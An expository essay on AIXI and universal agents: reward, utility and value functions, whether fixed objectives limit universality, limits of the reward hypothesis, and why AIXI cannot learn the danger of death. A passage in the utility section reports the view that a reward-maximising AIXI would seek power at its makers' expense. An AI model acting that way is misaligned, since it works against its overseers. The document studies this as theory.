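# Why a value function fixed in advance restricts a universal artificial agent

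## What is a universal agent, and who gives it its values?

A universal agent is a theoretical learner that starts out assuming almost nothing about its world and can in principle learn any world that a computer program could simulate. Nobody can build the ideal version, because no algorithm can carry out the calculation that defines it, but theorists study it as an upper limit on what learning and planning can achieve. The standard example is AIXI. Its inventor, Hutter, called it "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003).

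AIXI learns about its world from experience, but its designer fixes its goals before its first step. In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) argued that this restricts the agent. Their example was survival, a goal that can be stated in one word but that, they held, a lone agent cannot learn to pursue. Their argument depends on the details of how a universal agent works, so this section explains those first.

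### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, the agent performs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a number called the reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that specifies the next action for every possible history.

Hutter uses a long series of chess games as an example. Each step is one move, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only at the end of a game it has won. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play badly, so the agent instead maximises the sum of its rewards over many future steps, up to a limit called the horizon.

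If the agent knew its environment, it could simply calculate the best policy. AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every computable one at once. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. The starting probabilities, or prior, come from Ray Solomonoff, who turned Occam's razor into a formula in the 1960s. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight.

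Learning is then a matter of elimination. When a program's output contradicts the history, the program drops out, and the survivors keep their weights relative to one another. (This is all that Bayes' rule amounts to when every hypothesis makes definite predictions.) To plan, AIXI works out how much reward each policy would collect in each surviving program, averages those totals by weight, and takes the next action of the policy with the best average. With *a* for actions and *e* for percepts, Hutter's formula for the action at step *k* is

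$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\;\max_{p\,:\,p(e_{<k})=a_{<k}a}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{<k})=e_{<k}}2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^{pq}_{k:m}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term *V* is the total reward from step *k* to the horizon *m* if the agent follows policy *p* in environment *q*. The sum runs over every program *q* that reproduces the percepts so far when given the actions so far, weighting each by its simplicity. The two maximisations pick the best policy that fits the agent's own past, and then its next action.

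AIXI explores even though its formula has no term for exploration. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that, early on, an unfamiliar action can reveal something that raises later rewards, and the average already includes those rewards. AIXI stops exploring once it is sure enough of its environment. The paper calls AIXI "optimal" only in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, with these weights, and some other agent may well do better in any particular environment.

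### The prior, the utility function and the horizon

In AIXI the reward arrives with the percept, which makes it easy to miss that the agent's beliefs and its goals are separate components. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, pull them apart. Their general agent has a prior ρ over environments, a utility function *u* that gives a score between 0 and 1 to any history, and a horizon function *w* that sets how much the score at each future step counts. It values a history *h* at time *t* by the recursion

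$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

The worth of a history is its own weighted score plus the expected worth of the best next action, where the expectation is over the possible next observations *o*.

AIXI is the case where the prior is Solomonoff's and *u* returns the latest reward. Ring and Orseau describe three other agents by changing *u* and *w*. A goal-seeking agent scores 1 at the step where it reaches its goal and 0 at all others, with a horizon function that gives more weight to reaching it soon. A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. A knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories that were improbable under its prior, since those rule out the most hypotheses.

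Suppose a prediction-seeker and a knowledge-seeker share a prior and a past, and each must choose between two doors. One door hides a ticking clock and the other a crowd, and the agents agree exactly about what is behind each. The prediction-seeker will tend to choose the clock and the knowledge-seeker the crowd, and no further fact about clocks or crowds would lead them to make the same choice.

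Experience changes only one part of the recursion, the probabilities ρ(*o* | *ha*), because observations eliminate hypotheses as the history grows. The agent gets different numbers when it applies *u* to longer histories, but *u* itself does not change.

AIXI's rewards come from outside, but its designer has already written the goal of maximizing their sum into the formula. AIXI therefore has to learn which situations produce reward, but not whether reward is worth having. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI is uncertain about the reward function too and treats every computable one as a hypothesis. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, write that AIXI can learn any model of the environment but "can use only prior reward function". These descriptions can look inconsistent, but both are defensible if the first refers to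 what produces reward and the second to the fixed goal of maximizing it.

Hutter expected the rewards to come from people, who would eventually serve as the agent's environment. He wrote, "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". So an AIXI that served its makers would get its values from both a rule from its designer and a stream of numbers from whoever controls the reward.

### Reward, utility and value

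A toy environment from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) clearly illustrates the differences between three terms with similar names. An agent has two buttons. Button 1 always gives a reward of 1. Button 2 gives a reward of 2, but each press has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives, which one can interpret as the agent's death. The first reward is weighted by a half, the second by a quarter, and so on.

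The reward function assigns a number to a single step, here 1 or 2. The utility function assigns a number to a whole history. If utility is the discounted sum of rewards, an agent that presses button 2, collects twice and dies on the third press gets a utility of 2 × ½ + 2 × ¼ = 1.5. An agent that presses button 1 forever gets a utility of 1. The value function, as reinforcement learning uses the term, is how much reward the agent can expect from its present situation if it follows a given policy. Pressing button 1 forever has a value of 1. Pressing button 2 forever has a value of only ⅔, since half the time the agent dies before its first reward. An agent that presses button 2 can therefore get lucky and end up with more utility than one that presses button 1, even though it followed the worse policy.

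Utility need not be a sum of rewards. An agent whose utility depended only on being alive at step ten would leave button 2 alone, however large the reward for pressing it. Wyeth and Hutter worked out the mathematics of a version of AIXI that allows such utility functions, which Orseau's earlier work had only sketched. They proved that an optimal policy exists as long as the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that the distant future cannot change the utility much. Without that condition, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, if a single press at step *t* gives a utility of 1 − 1/*t* and there is no penalty for waiting, the agent should press eventually, but pressing one step later is always better.

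Value functions change with the agent's beliefs. An agent that wrongly believed button 2 was safe would put the value of pressing it forever at 2. An agent can even learn its value function from scratch. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, a universal agent that keeps no model of its environment. AIQI directly predicts how much reward will follow each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, though it occasionally acts at random. The paper proves that AIQI's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, provided that its hypotheses include the true one. AIQI learns its value function but does not learn what to value, because the rewards it predicts are given in its percepts.

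Potapov and Rodionov use "value function" more loosely than textbooks do. When Potapov and colleagues object to an "invariable value function given a priori", they mean the objective, which is what the agent tries to maximise. The textbook meaning doesn't fit, because AIXI recalculates its expectations after every percept. The follow-up paper on empathy uses the term in both senses, for expected reward beside the formula and for what other people want elsewhere. In their argument about survival, the term can safely be read as "objective" throughout.

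### What "unbiased" means

Hutter calls a model unbiased when it does not depend on which environment is the true one. AIXI assumes only that some computable probability distribution generates its percepts. It has no built-in expectation that objects persist when out of sight, that other creatures have minds, or that fire burns. It assigns higher prior probability to simpler environments and does not otherwise favour any environment.

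Simplicity, however, depends on the language the programs are written in, that is, on the choice of universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). For pure prediction the choice matters little, because switching machines changes the number of errors only by a constant. Hutter expected it to matter little for AIXI too. Twelve years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee holds for an agent that acts.

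Their "dogmatic prior" is designed to keep an agent following a chosen policy, which can be any computable policy, however silly. It puts nearly all its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The agent therefore follows the policy unless it expects close to zero reward from doing so. While it does, it never sees evidence against its belief that departing would end all reward, so that belief never weakens. Yet the prior gives some weight to every computable environment, so by the formal definition it is as universal as any other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still presents AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for single agents, but warns that a bad prior can keep it from ever coming to act optimally.

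"Unbiased" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. Potapov and Rodionov saw the dependence on the machine as an opportunity. In *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013), they wrote that they wanted their agent "to be universal, but biased towards our world", and that choosing the machine was a convenient way to build in prior knowledge.

### The argument of 2012

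Potapov and Rodionov worked at AIDEUS, a group in Russia, and wrote the 2012 paper with Andrew Myasnikov and Galymzhan Begimov. They saw artificial intelligence research as stuck at two extremes. Cognitive architectures, which combine modules for functions such as perception, memory and planning, run on real computers but can represent only the kinds of regularity their builders allowed for. Universal agents can represent any regularity but are far too slow to be practical. To explain a single million-bit image, a direct search would have to go through far more than 10<sup>100,000</sup> candidate programs. Even with unlimited computing, an agent with no head start would need a vast amount of real-world experience, and they suspected that it might have to repeat the whole of evolution.

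Their remedy was to start from the universal agent and add what they called "cognitive bias". They used the term for prior knowledge about our world and shortcuts for searching it, not for the errors of reasoning that psychologists study under that name. Human vision, for instance, is tuned to the regularities that natural scenes usually contain, which makes it fast, but people can still learn to recognise almost any pattern. A built-in theory of mind would likewise make hypotheses about other agents more probable from the start. To keep the agent universal, each addition may shift the weights and speed up the search, but it may not rule out any hypothesis.

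Potapov and colleagues claim that, in general, perception, planning, knowledge, memory, attention, motivation and social interaction save a universal agent time and computation but add nothing to what it could eventually do. Motivation fits this pattern poorly, as they recognize. They write that an unbiased agent, given enough time, could learn from society the knowledge and search methods it lacks, but add in brackets that this may not be true of value functions. They also suggest that a fixed objective makes an agent less universal.

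The argument fills four paragraphs and contains no mathematics. It starts from the assumption that the agent's goal is to survive. The direct way to express this goal is an objective with two values, one for "alive" and one for "dead". But a single agent without specific prior knowledge cannot predict the dead state, because it has never been dead. Only evolution, working on many agents, can optimise such an objective.

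A designer might then try a more informative signal. Pain signals to an animal that it is getting closer to death, and pleasure that it is moving away. The paper calls such signals survival heuristics, and includes the emotions among them, as well as curiosity if a designer builds it in. These heuristics are sometimes wrong, because staying alive can mean enduring pain or refusing a pleasure. An agent built to maximise them will do so even when this doesn't help it survive.

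From this they conclude that nobody can precisely state survival, or friendliness to humans, as a finished objective for an intelligence that does not yet know anything. In their view, either the designer must build in a great deal of bias from the start, or the agent must learn better objectives during its life. In 2012 there was hardly any literature on the second option for universal agents, and the one example they cited was Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*.

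## Does a fixed value function make an agent less universal?

Potapov and colleagues first mention the fixed objective well before they discuss survival, in a single sentence where they write that a "prior and invariable value function can be considered as a decrease of universality". They give no argument for it there. Whether they are right depends on what is fixed.

AIXI follows the rule "maximise the reward received" and cannot revise it. The environment determines what earns a reward, and AIXI can affect the source of the reward only by acting on the environment. A dog trained with treats is in much the same position. Training does not change its liking for treats, and it cannot decide to stop caring about them, but its owner can change what it must do to earn one, such as sitting today and fetching tomorrow.

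Someone who calls AIXI's values fixed could mean that the rule is fixed, that the source of the reward is fixed, or that the agent can't revise its values. An objection to one of these may not apply to the others.

### One agent for every task

The best defence of AIXI comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), who wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to machines as well as people. In *Universal Intelligence*, they informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent then needs a way to find out its goal. They rejected building the goal in because it "limits each agent to just one goal", which is close to the complaint Potapov and colleagues made five years later. Legg and Hutter also thought that explaining the goal in words would demand too much of the agent, since explanation does not work very well even on a dog or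 a cat.

Legg and Hutter's compromise is reward, a channel that carries one number indicating how good the agent's current situation is. They admit that "in a sense its goal is fixed", but they think this is "not particularly limiting", because anything could cause the reward. The same agent can earn it by winning at chess or by solving a puzzle. To set a new task, one changes only the environment.

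They turned this into a measure. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here *E* is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Each environment includes its own source of reward, so an average over environments is also an average over goals. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low score because it earns very little reward outside chess. A crude agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI has the highest possible score because the measure is based on AIXI's equations.

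A fixed value function is no disadvantage by this measure, since no agent scores higher than AIXI, even one that can revise its values. But this result is to be expected, because the measure counts only reward, and an agent that came to value something else could at best tie with AIXI. The knowledge-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau describe might learn more about its world than AIXI does and still score badly. Someone who doubts that reward is the right thing to count therefore has no reason to find the score persuasive.

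The weights are also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight. That justification seems even weaker for goals. Simplicity may be some evidence that a hypothesis is true, but it is harder to see why a goal should count for more because it takes fewer bits to state. A goal such as "keep the house tidy without annoying anyone" would take a great many bits, and so would get little weight.

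### Who builds the source of the reward?

The defence works only if somebody supplies the rewards. Legg and Hutter come close to saying so. They grant that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents, and that a more accurate framework would have a separate "goal system" that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They treat this system as part of the environment because that is enough for their purposes. This does not harm the mathematics, but it hides the large job of designing the goal system.

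Expressing a goal as a numerical reward is easy for chess, because the rules already define a win, but not for a household robot. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) repeat an earlier remark about how hard it is to choose a sensible penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork on the floor. The flexibility that Legg and Hutter describe is real, but it belongs to whoever controls the reward, because AIXI can pursue a huge range of goals only if someone else has already turned them into numbers.

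Reinforcement learning, the field that studies agents of this kind, adopted this division of labour deliberately. In the 1998 edition of their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote that "the reward function must necessarily be fixed", a line that Potapov and Rodionov quote with disapproval. The second edition, *Reinforcement learning* (2018), gives the reason in a passage that the online notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reproduce. The computation of the reward defines the task, so it has to lie outside the agent and "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may know a good deal about how its rewards are computed, but it may not rewrite the computation.

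"Fixed" here means outside the agent's control, not constant over time. An owner can change their mind about what deserves a reward, and AIXI can learn to expect this because its hypotheses include environments whose behaviour changes as the history grows. The word "arbitrarily" also matters, because Potapov and colleagues want an agent that learns better values during its life, not one that can set itself any task it likes. It is at least possible to want that and still agree with Sutton and Barto about the exam.

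### Which goals can rewards express?

The defence so far also relies on the assumption that rewards can express any goal worth having. Sutton stated this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. For years researchers mostly assumed this, but there are now theorems about it.

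Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learner, Bob. Bob maximises reward, and Alice can choose any reward function that is Markov. This means the reward depends only on the current situation, the action and perhaps the next situation, not on anything earlier. They prove that Alice cannot convey some tasks this way.

In one of their examples, Bob walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button. Alice wants him to press red in one room and blue in the other, and doesn't mind which room gets which color. Both arrangements must therefore be best policies. If red in the first room and blue in the second is a best policy, then red is a best choice in the first room. If the reverse is also a best policy, then red is a best choice in the second room too. But then pressing red in both rooms is just as good, which Alice wanted to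 rule out.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, usually with four situations and three actions. In nearly every condition they tested, some of these sets had no Markov reward function that made exactly the acceptable policies optimal. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets had such a function. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function for a known environment or reports that none exists.

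Another of their theorems is more relevant to an agent that knows nothing about its environment in advance. It shows that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having a single one that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will inhabit before she writes his rewards, but the designer of a universal agent is assumed not to know which environment the agent will face. This theorem comes closer than anything else in this literature to proving the 2012 claim, though it applies only to Markov rewards.

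AIXI's rewards can depend on its history. Alice's problem with the buttons disappears if she can give Bob a reward of 1 whenever he presses a different colour from last time. Abel and colleagues set such rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes learning hard. That is a serious problem for a real machine but not for AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, keeps its whole history and considers every computable way in which rewards could depend on it.

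How far does this go? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answered with a list of exact conditions. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
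- **Transitivity.** The preferences do not go round in a circle.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, then some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

Preferences that satisfy all four conditions have a utility function *u* whose expected value ranks every gamble correctly. If rewards may depend on the whole history, these conditions are also enough to express the preferences as a sum of rewards. The designer sets the reward at each step to the change in utility that the step caused, *u*(history with the new step) − *u*(history without it), and over a lifetime these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

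A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. With it, the utility of a history that begins with step *t* and continues with *h* takes the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step and γ(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1. Because γ(*t*) is never negative, an early step can shrink the difference between two futures but cannot reverse which is better. Alice's preferences do reverse. After red in the first room she wants blue in the second, and after blue she wants red.

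The four older axioms exclude some goals even for AIXI. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service that keeps the average risk of an accident under a limit. It prefers a slow plan within the limit to a fast plan slightly over it. Now suppose the company must choose between two coin flips, one between the slow plan and a third, extremely safe plan, and the other between the fast plan and that same safe plan. Both coin flips keep the average risk within the limit, so the company prefers the one that includes the fast plan. This reversal violates the independence axiom. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies goals of this general kind, which involve several objectives or risk aversion.

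If survival is an agent's only goal, the designer can easily express it by giving a reward of 1 for every step the agent is alive. But a preference that puts survival absolutely ahead of all other goals violates continuity. If an agent wanted apples but would not accept even the tiniest risk of death to get one, no gamble between living with an apple and dying would be exactly as good to it as living without an apple, so no reward function could express its preference. How much this matters is debatable, because people who say they would never risk their lives for money will still cross a busy road to collect some.

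### AIXI with any utility function

A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, asks whether AIXI and the measure of Legg and Hutter could use utility functions in place of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter do this for AIXI. In their version the environment need only produce observations. The agent keeps AIXI's beliefs ξ about environments and chooses the policy π with the highest expected utility,

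$$V^{\pi}_{\xi,u}=\int u\;dP_{\xi^{\pi}}$$

The integral averages *u* over all the histories that could result from following π, weighting each by the probability the agent assigns to it. In ordinary AIXI, *u* is the sum of discounted rewards. Some hypotheses predict only a finite history, which theorists sometimes interpret as the agent's death, so *u* must also assign a value to finite histories.

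Wyeth and Hutter are motivated partly by safety. They think that AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power even at its makers' expense, whatever rewards the makers gave it. They suggest that a "user-specifiable utility function" may be preferable.

Their proof that a best policy exists requires *u* to be continuous, which is a different requirement from the continuity axiom above. The button that gives a utility of 1 − 1/*t* for a single press at step *t* doesn't meet this requirement. Pressing one step later always gives more, but never pressing gives 0, the lowest possible utility. Choosing the step at random doesn't help, because the agent could always do better by adding one step to whatever number came up. The agent can get an expected utility as close to 1 as it likes, but no policy reaches 1.

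Continuity rules this out by requiring that later events make less difference to a history's value. Among the histories that match the never-press history for the first *n* steps, some are worth 0 and others nearly 1, however large *n* is. If the value function were continuous, that gap would shrink to nothing as *n* grew. Discounting is one way to make it shrink. If a press at step *t* counts for only 2<sup>−t</sup> of its face value, pressing at step 2 is worth ⅛, pressing at step 3 is worth 1/12, and later presses are worth even less, so the best policy is to press at step 2.

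A utility of 1 for living forever and 0 for ever dying is not continuous, because however long the agent has survived, a later death would still change the utility from 1 to 0. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a best policy for this goal, although one may exist. The theorem does cover the goal of being alive at step one million, and it covers a sum over all the steps the agent is alive, as long as later steps count for less and less. A designer who wants the theorem's guarantee has to specify how much the distant future matters, not only that the agent should survive.

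For this version of AIXI, maximising the reward received is only one possible goal among many. But somebody must still choose *u* before the agent's first step, and the agent cannot revise it. In one respect the new agent is more rigid than the old one. An owner who hands out rewards can change what they are for halfway through the agent's life, but cannot redirect an agent whose utility function ignores the owner. The designer can avoid this by making *u* depend on what the owner later says, but must do so at the start, and the agent then takes its values from someone else again.

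The same limit applies to richer ways of writing goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list several that can express more than Markov rewards can, including goals with strict priorities and goals stated in temporal logic. They also remark that researchers typically take goals as fixed. A more expressive language lets a designer specify more kinds of goals, but it doesn't help a designer who doesn't yet know which goal to specify.

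The sentence from 2012 is mostly wrong if it is about the range of goals one could give a universal agent. The exceptions are preferences that break the axioms and goals for which no best policy exists, and Potapov and colleagues don't seem to have had either in mind. Their claim is much stronger if universality includes working out what to pursue. AIXI can learn almost anything about its world, but it cannot learn that its utility function was a poor choice, and any rule that allowed it to would have to be built in from the start.

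## Why can a single agent not learn survival from its own experience?

The survival value function described by Potapov and colleagues can be written as 1 for every step at which the agent is alive and 0 for every step at which it is dead. If the agent records its action and the value of each step, every recorded value will be 1, because a dead agent can't record a 0.

An ordinary reinforcement learner would use this record to estimate how much reward follows each situation. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, an endless run of ones is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Every situation in the record led to more ones, so the agent learns to value them all at 10. It values the edge of a cliff as highly as its bed, and has no reason from the record to prefer one action over another.

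The true values can be very different. Suppose crossing a road kills the agent one time in ten, and staying at home is perfectly safe. Staying at home forever is worth 10. Crossing once and then staying at home is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and crossing at every step is worth only about 4.7. The agent can't learn this from its record, because only a fatal crossing would reveal the danger, and a fatal crossing ends the record.

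### Twenty safe crossings

A Bayesian agent has an advantage here because it can consider hypotheses about things it has never seen. Suppose it thinks the road is either completely safe or kills with probability 0.1 at each crossing, and gives the two hypotheses even odds. Before its first crossing, it puts the risk of dying on that crossing at 5%.

It crosses and survives. The safe hypothesis gave this outcome a probability of 1 and the dangerous hypothesis gave it 0.9, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9. The same happens after every crossing, and after *n* of them

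$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid n\text{ crossings survived})=\frac{0.9^{n}}{1+0.9^{n}}$$

| Crossings survived | Belief that the road is dangerous | Predicted risk of the next crossing | Chance of getting this far on a dangerous road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 3.7% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

After surviving 20 crossings, the agent estimates that the next one carries a risk of about 1%. If the road is dangerous, the risk is still 10%. An agent that never crosses learns nothing about the road, so its belief that the road is dangerous stays at 0.5 however long it lives.

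A Bayesian's beliefs can normally move in either direction, and the possible changes balance out on average, as they do here. Before the first crossing, the agent believes the road is dangerous with probability 0.5. It sees a 5% chance of dying, which would prove the road dangerous and raise that probability to 1, and a 95% chance of surviving, which would lower it to about 0.47. The weighted average of the two is 0.5. But the agent is dead in the case where its belief should rise, so crossing can only make a living agent less worried.

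In the example, an agent that cares only about survival should stay at home, because crossing carries a 5% risk of death and the agent already knows that home is safe. A less informed agent has to consider that staying at home might kill it. Suppose it has the same doubts about both options, so that each is independently equally likely to be safe or to kill it one time in ten. It tries the road first and survives. It now puts the risk at 4.7% for the road and 5% for home, so it crosses again.

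Planning further ahead doesn't help. Over 20 steps, the agent gives itself a 56% chance of surviving if it always makes the same choice, and a 45% chance if it divides its time equally. It therefore judges that the best plan is to pick one option at the start and never switch. If it picks the road and the road is dangerous, it will follow this plan until it dies. In the 2012 argument, the claim that a single agent can't predict the dead state is qualified by the phrase "without some specific prior knowledge". An agent can avoid a danger it has never met, but only if its prior happened to favor the safe choice.

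### Is the survivor making a mistake?

The agent with 20 safe crossings may seem to have relied on a biased sample. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that a similar bias leads people to systematically underestimate how often catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions occur. People estimate these risks from how often the events happened in the past, but nobody can find a past event that wiped out all observers.

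They give an example in which each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. A period then has a 50% chance of passing without an eruption and a 5% chance of containing one that life survives. Among the periods that life gets through, only 5 in 55, or 1 in 11, contain an eruption. A geologist in this world would typically estimate an eruption rate 5.5 times too low.

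Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that geologists should not multiply the rate they find by 5.5. In the violent world of the example, life has a 55% chance of surviving each period, so its chance of surviving 20 periods is about 1 in 156,000. In a milder world where eruptions really do occur in 1 period out of 11, that chance is about 18%. A geologist who is alive after 20 periods therefore has strong evidence of living in the milder world. Thomas shows that this effect cancels the bias that multiplying by 5.5 would correct, so the observed rate is still a good estimate.

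Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. Unlike any human, the Martian would have survived to notice an eruption that ended life on Earth. But the Martian and humans have the same geological records, and Thomas argues that they should draw the same conclusion from them. The argument depends on the disputed principle that people should go by the known chances even when an event affects how many observers there are.

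Thomas seems to be right, at least about the road. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, half of them on safe roads and half on dangerous ones. After 20 crossings, all 500 agents on the safe roads are alive, along with about 61 of the others. So 11% of the survivors are on dangerous roads, and each survivor is reasoning correctly when it thinks there is an 11% chance that its own road is dangerous.

But about 439 agents are dead. A Martian watching one of them would have shared the agent's beliefs while it lived, then learned from its death that the road was dangerous. The agent itself can never use that lesson. The 2012 argument is therefore consistent with everything Thomas says. It doesn't depend on survivors being biased, only on the evidence that would correct an agent coming too late for that agent to act on it.

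### How AIXI represents its own death

The agent on the road had only a few hypotheses, all chosen by hand, but much the same thing happens to AIXI, which considers every computable environment. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves this using a definition of death based on a technical oddity in AIXI's mathematics.

Some of the programs that AIXI treats as hypotheses stop producing percepts at some point, for example because they get stuck in an endless loop. No algorithm can pick out all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to keep them on its list. Suppose that 3% of the remaining weight belongs to programs that would produce nothing after AIXI's next action. Then the probabilities that AIXI gives to all the possible next percepts add up to only 97%. Mathematicians call a set of probabilities that may fall short in this way a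 semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

$$L_{\nu}(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

Here ν(*e* | *ha*) is the probability of the percept *e* after the history *h* and the action *a*. The formula applies both to a single environment and to AIXI's weighted mixture of all environments.

Martin and colleagues interpret this loss as the chance that the agent dies at the next step. A policy needs a percept before it can specify another action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. The definition allows any sequence of death probabilities, because for each one there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

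Another natural way to model death is as a state from which the agent never returns. Their Theorem 5 shows that the two definitions are equivalent for a reward-maximising agent, as long as the dead state gives a reward of 0. To prove this, they take an environment with some probability missing and add a "death percept" that carries no reward. This percept has exactly the missing probability and repeats forever once it appears. The new environment has no missing probability, but every policy keeps its value because the added terms are all multiplied by a reward of 0.

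AIXI therefore acts as if death gave a reward of 0, although nobody specified that value. If it receives a reward of 1 at every step it lives, it has the survival value function. The 2012 paper's claim that a lone agent cannot predict the dead state is also slightly wrong. AIXI assigns some probability to its own death from the first step, and the difficulty is how that probability changes afterwards.

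The equivalence depends on how one defines value. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, pointed out that Hutter's original definition for an endless horizon "conditions on surviving forever". That definition counts rewards only in histories that never end, so fifty good years followed by death would contribute no value. They recommended a recursive definition that keeps the rewards an agent earned before it died, and Martin and colleagues use this recursive definition.

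A designer could also remove the missing probability. Solomonoff suggested dividing each probability by the total, so that a total of 97% becomes 100%. But an agent that did this would ignore every hypothesis in which its percepts stop. It could still represent death as a state with no reward, but only if one of the remaining hypotheses described death that way.

### What survival does to AIXI's beliefs

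The theorems about learning also depend on this rescaling. For any environment μ that sometimes kills the agent, rescaling the percept probabilities to sum to one gives an environment μ<sub>norm</sub> that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. In the road example, the safe hypothesis is the rescaled version of the dangerous one.

Theorem 10 says that AIXI's belief in a dangerous environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe twin. If *w* stands for the weight that AIXI gives to a hypothesis after a certain history, then surviving one more step changes the ratio of the weights like this:

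$$\frac{w_{\mu}(hae)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(hae)}=\frac{w_{\mu}(h)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h)}\,\bigl(1-L_{\mu}(ha)\bigr)$$

The last factor is the chance of survival according to μ. With a 10% risk of death it is 0.9, the factor by which the agent on the road multiplied its odds. The more danger AIXI survives, the faster its belief shifts towards the twin. The theorem assumes that the twin is one of AIXI's hypotheses. This assumption is mild, because a short addition to the program for a computable environment is enough to do the rescaling.

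The theorem allows AIXI to take danger in general more seriously after a near miss. But the twin predicts every near miss at least as well as the dangerous environment does, so only death could favour the dangerous environment over its twin.

Theorem 11 shows that if the true environment is computable and sometimes kills the agent, AIXI's estimated chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes. By Theorem 9, the same happens in a safe environment. AIXI therefore ends up equally confident that it will survive, whether or not that confidence is justified.

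The proof uses the squared difference, at each step, between the probabilities that AIXI and the safe twin assign to the next percept. By a standard result about Solomonoff's prior, the expected sum of these squares over the agent's whole life is at most ln 2 × *K*(μ<sub>norm</sub>), or about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the twin. Since the sum stays finite over infinitely many steps, the differences must shrink towards zero. AIXI's predictions therefore approach the twin's, and since the twin has no missing probability, AIXI's missing probability also approaches zero. The bound relies on Solomonoff's prior, so the theorem doesn't extend to every Bayesian agent.

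Theorem 11 is about the infinite long run, which limits its relevance when the agent can die. On a road with a 10% risk of death at every step, the chance of surviving 100 steps is about 1 in 38,000. The theorem is true there, but it describes a future that almost no agent reaches. It matters more where the danger is rare or fades with time, so that an agent has a real chance of living on. Theorem 10 doesn't have this limitation, because it applies from the first step, and the table shows how large the effect can be within 20 steps.

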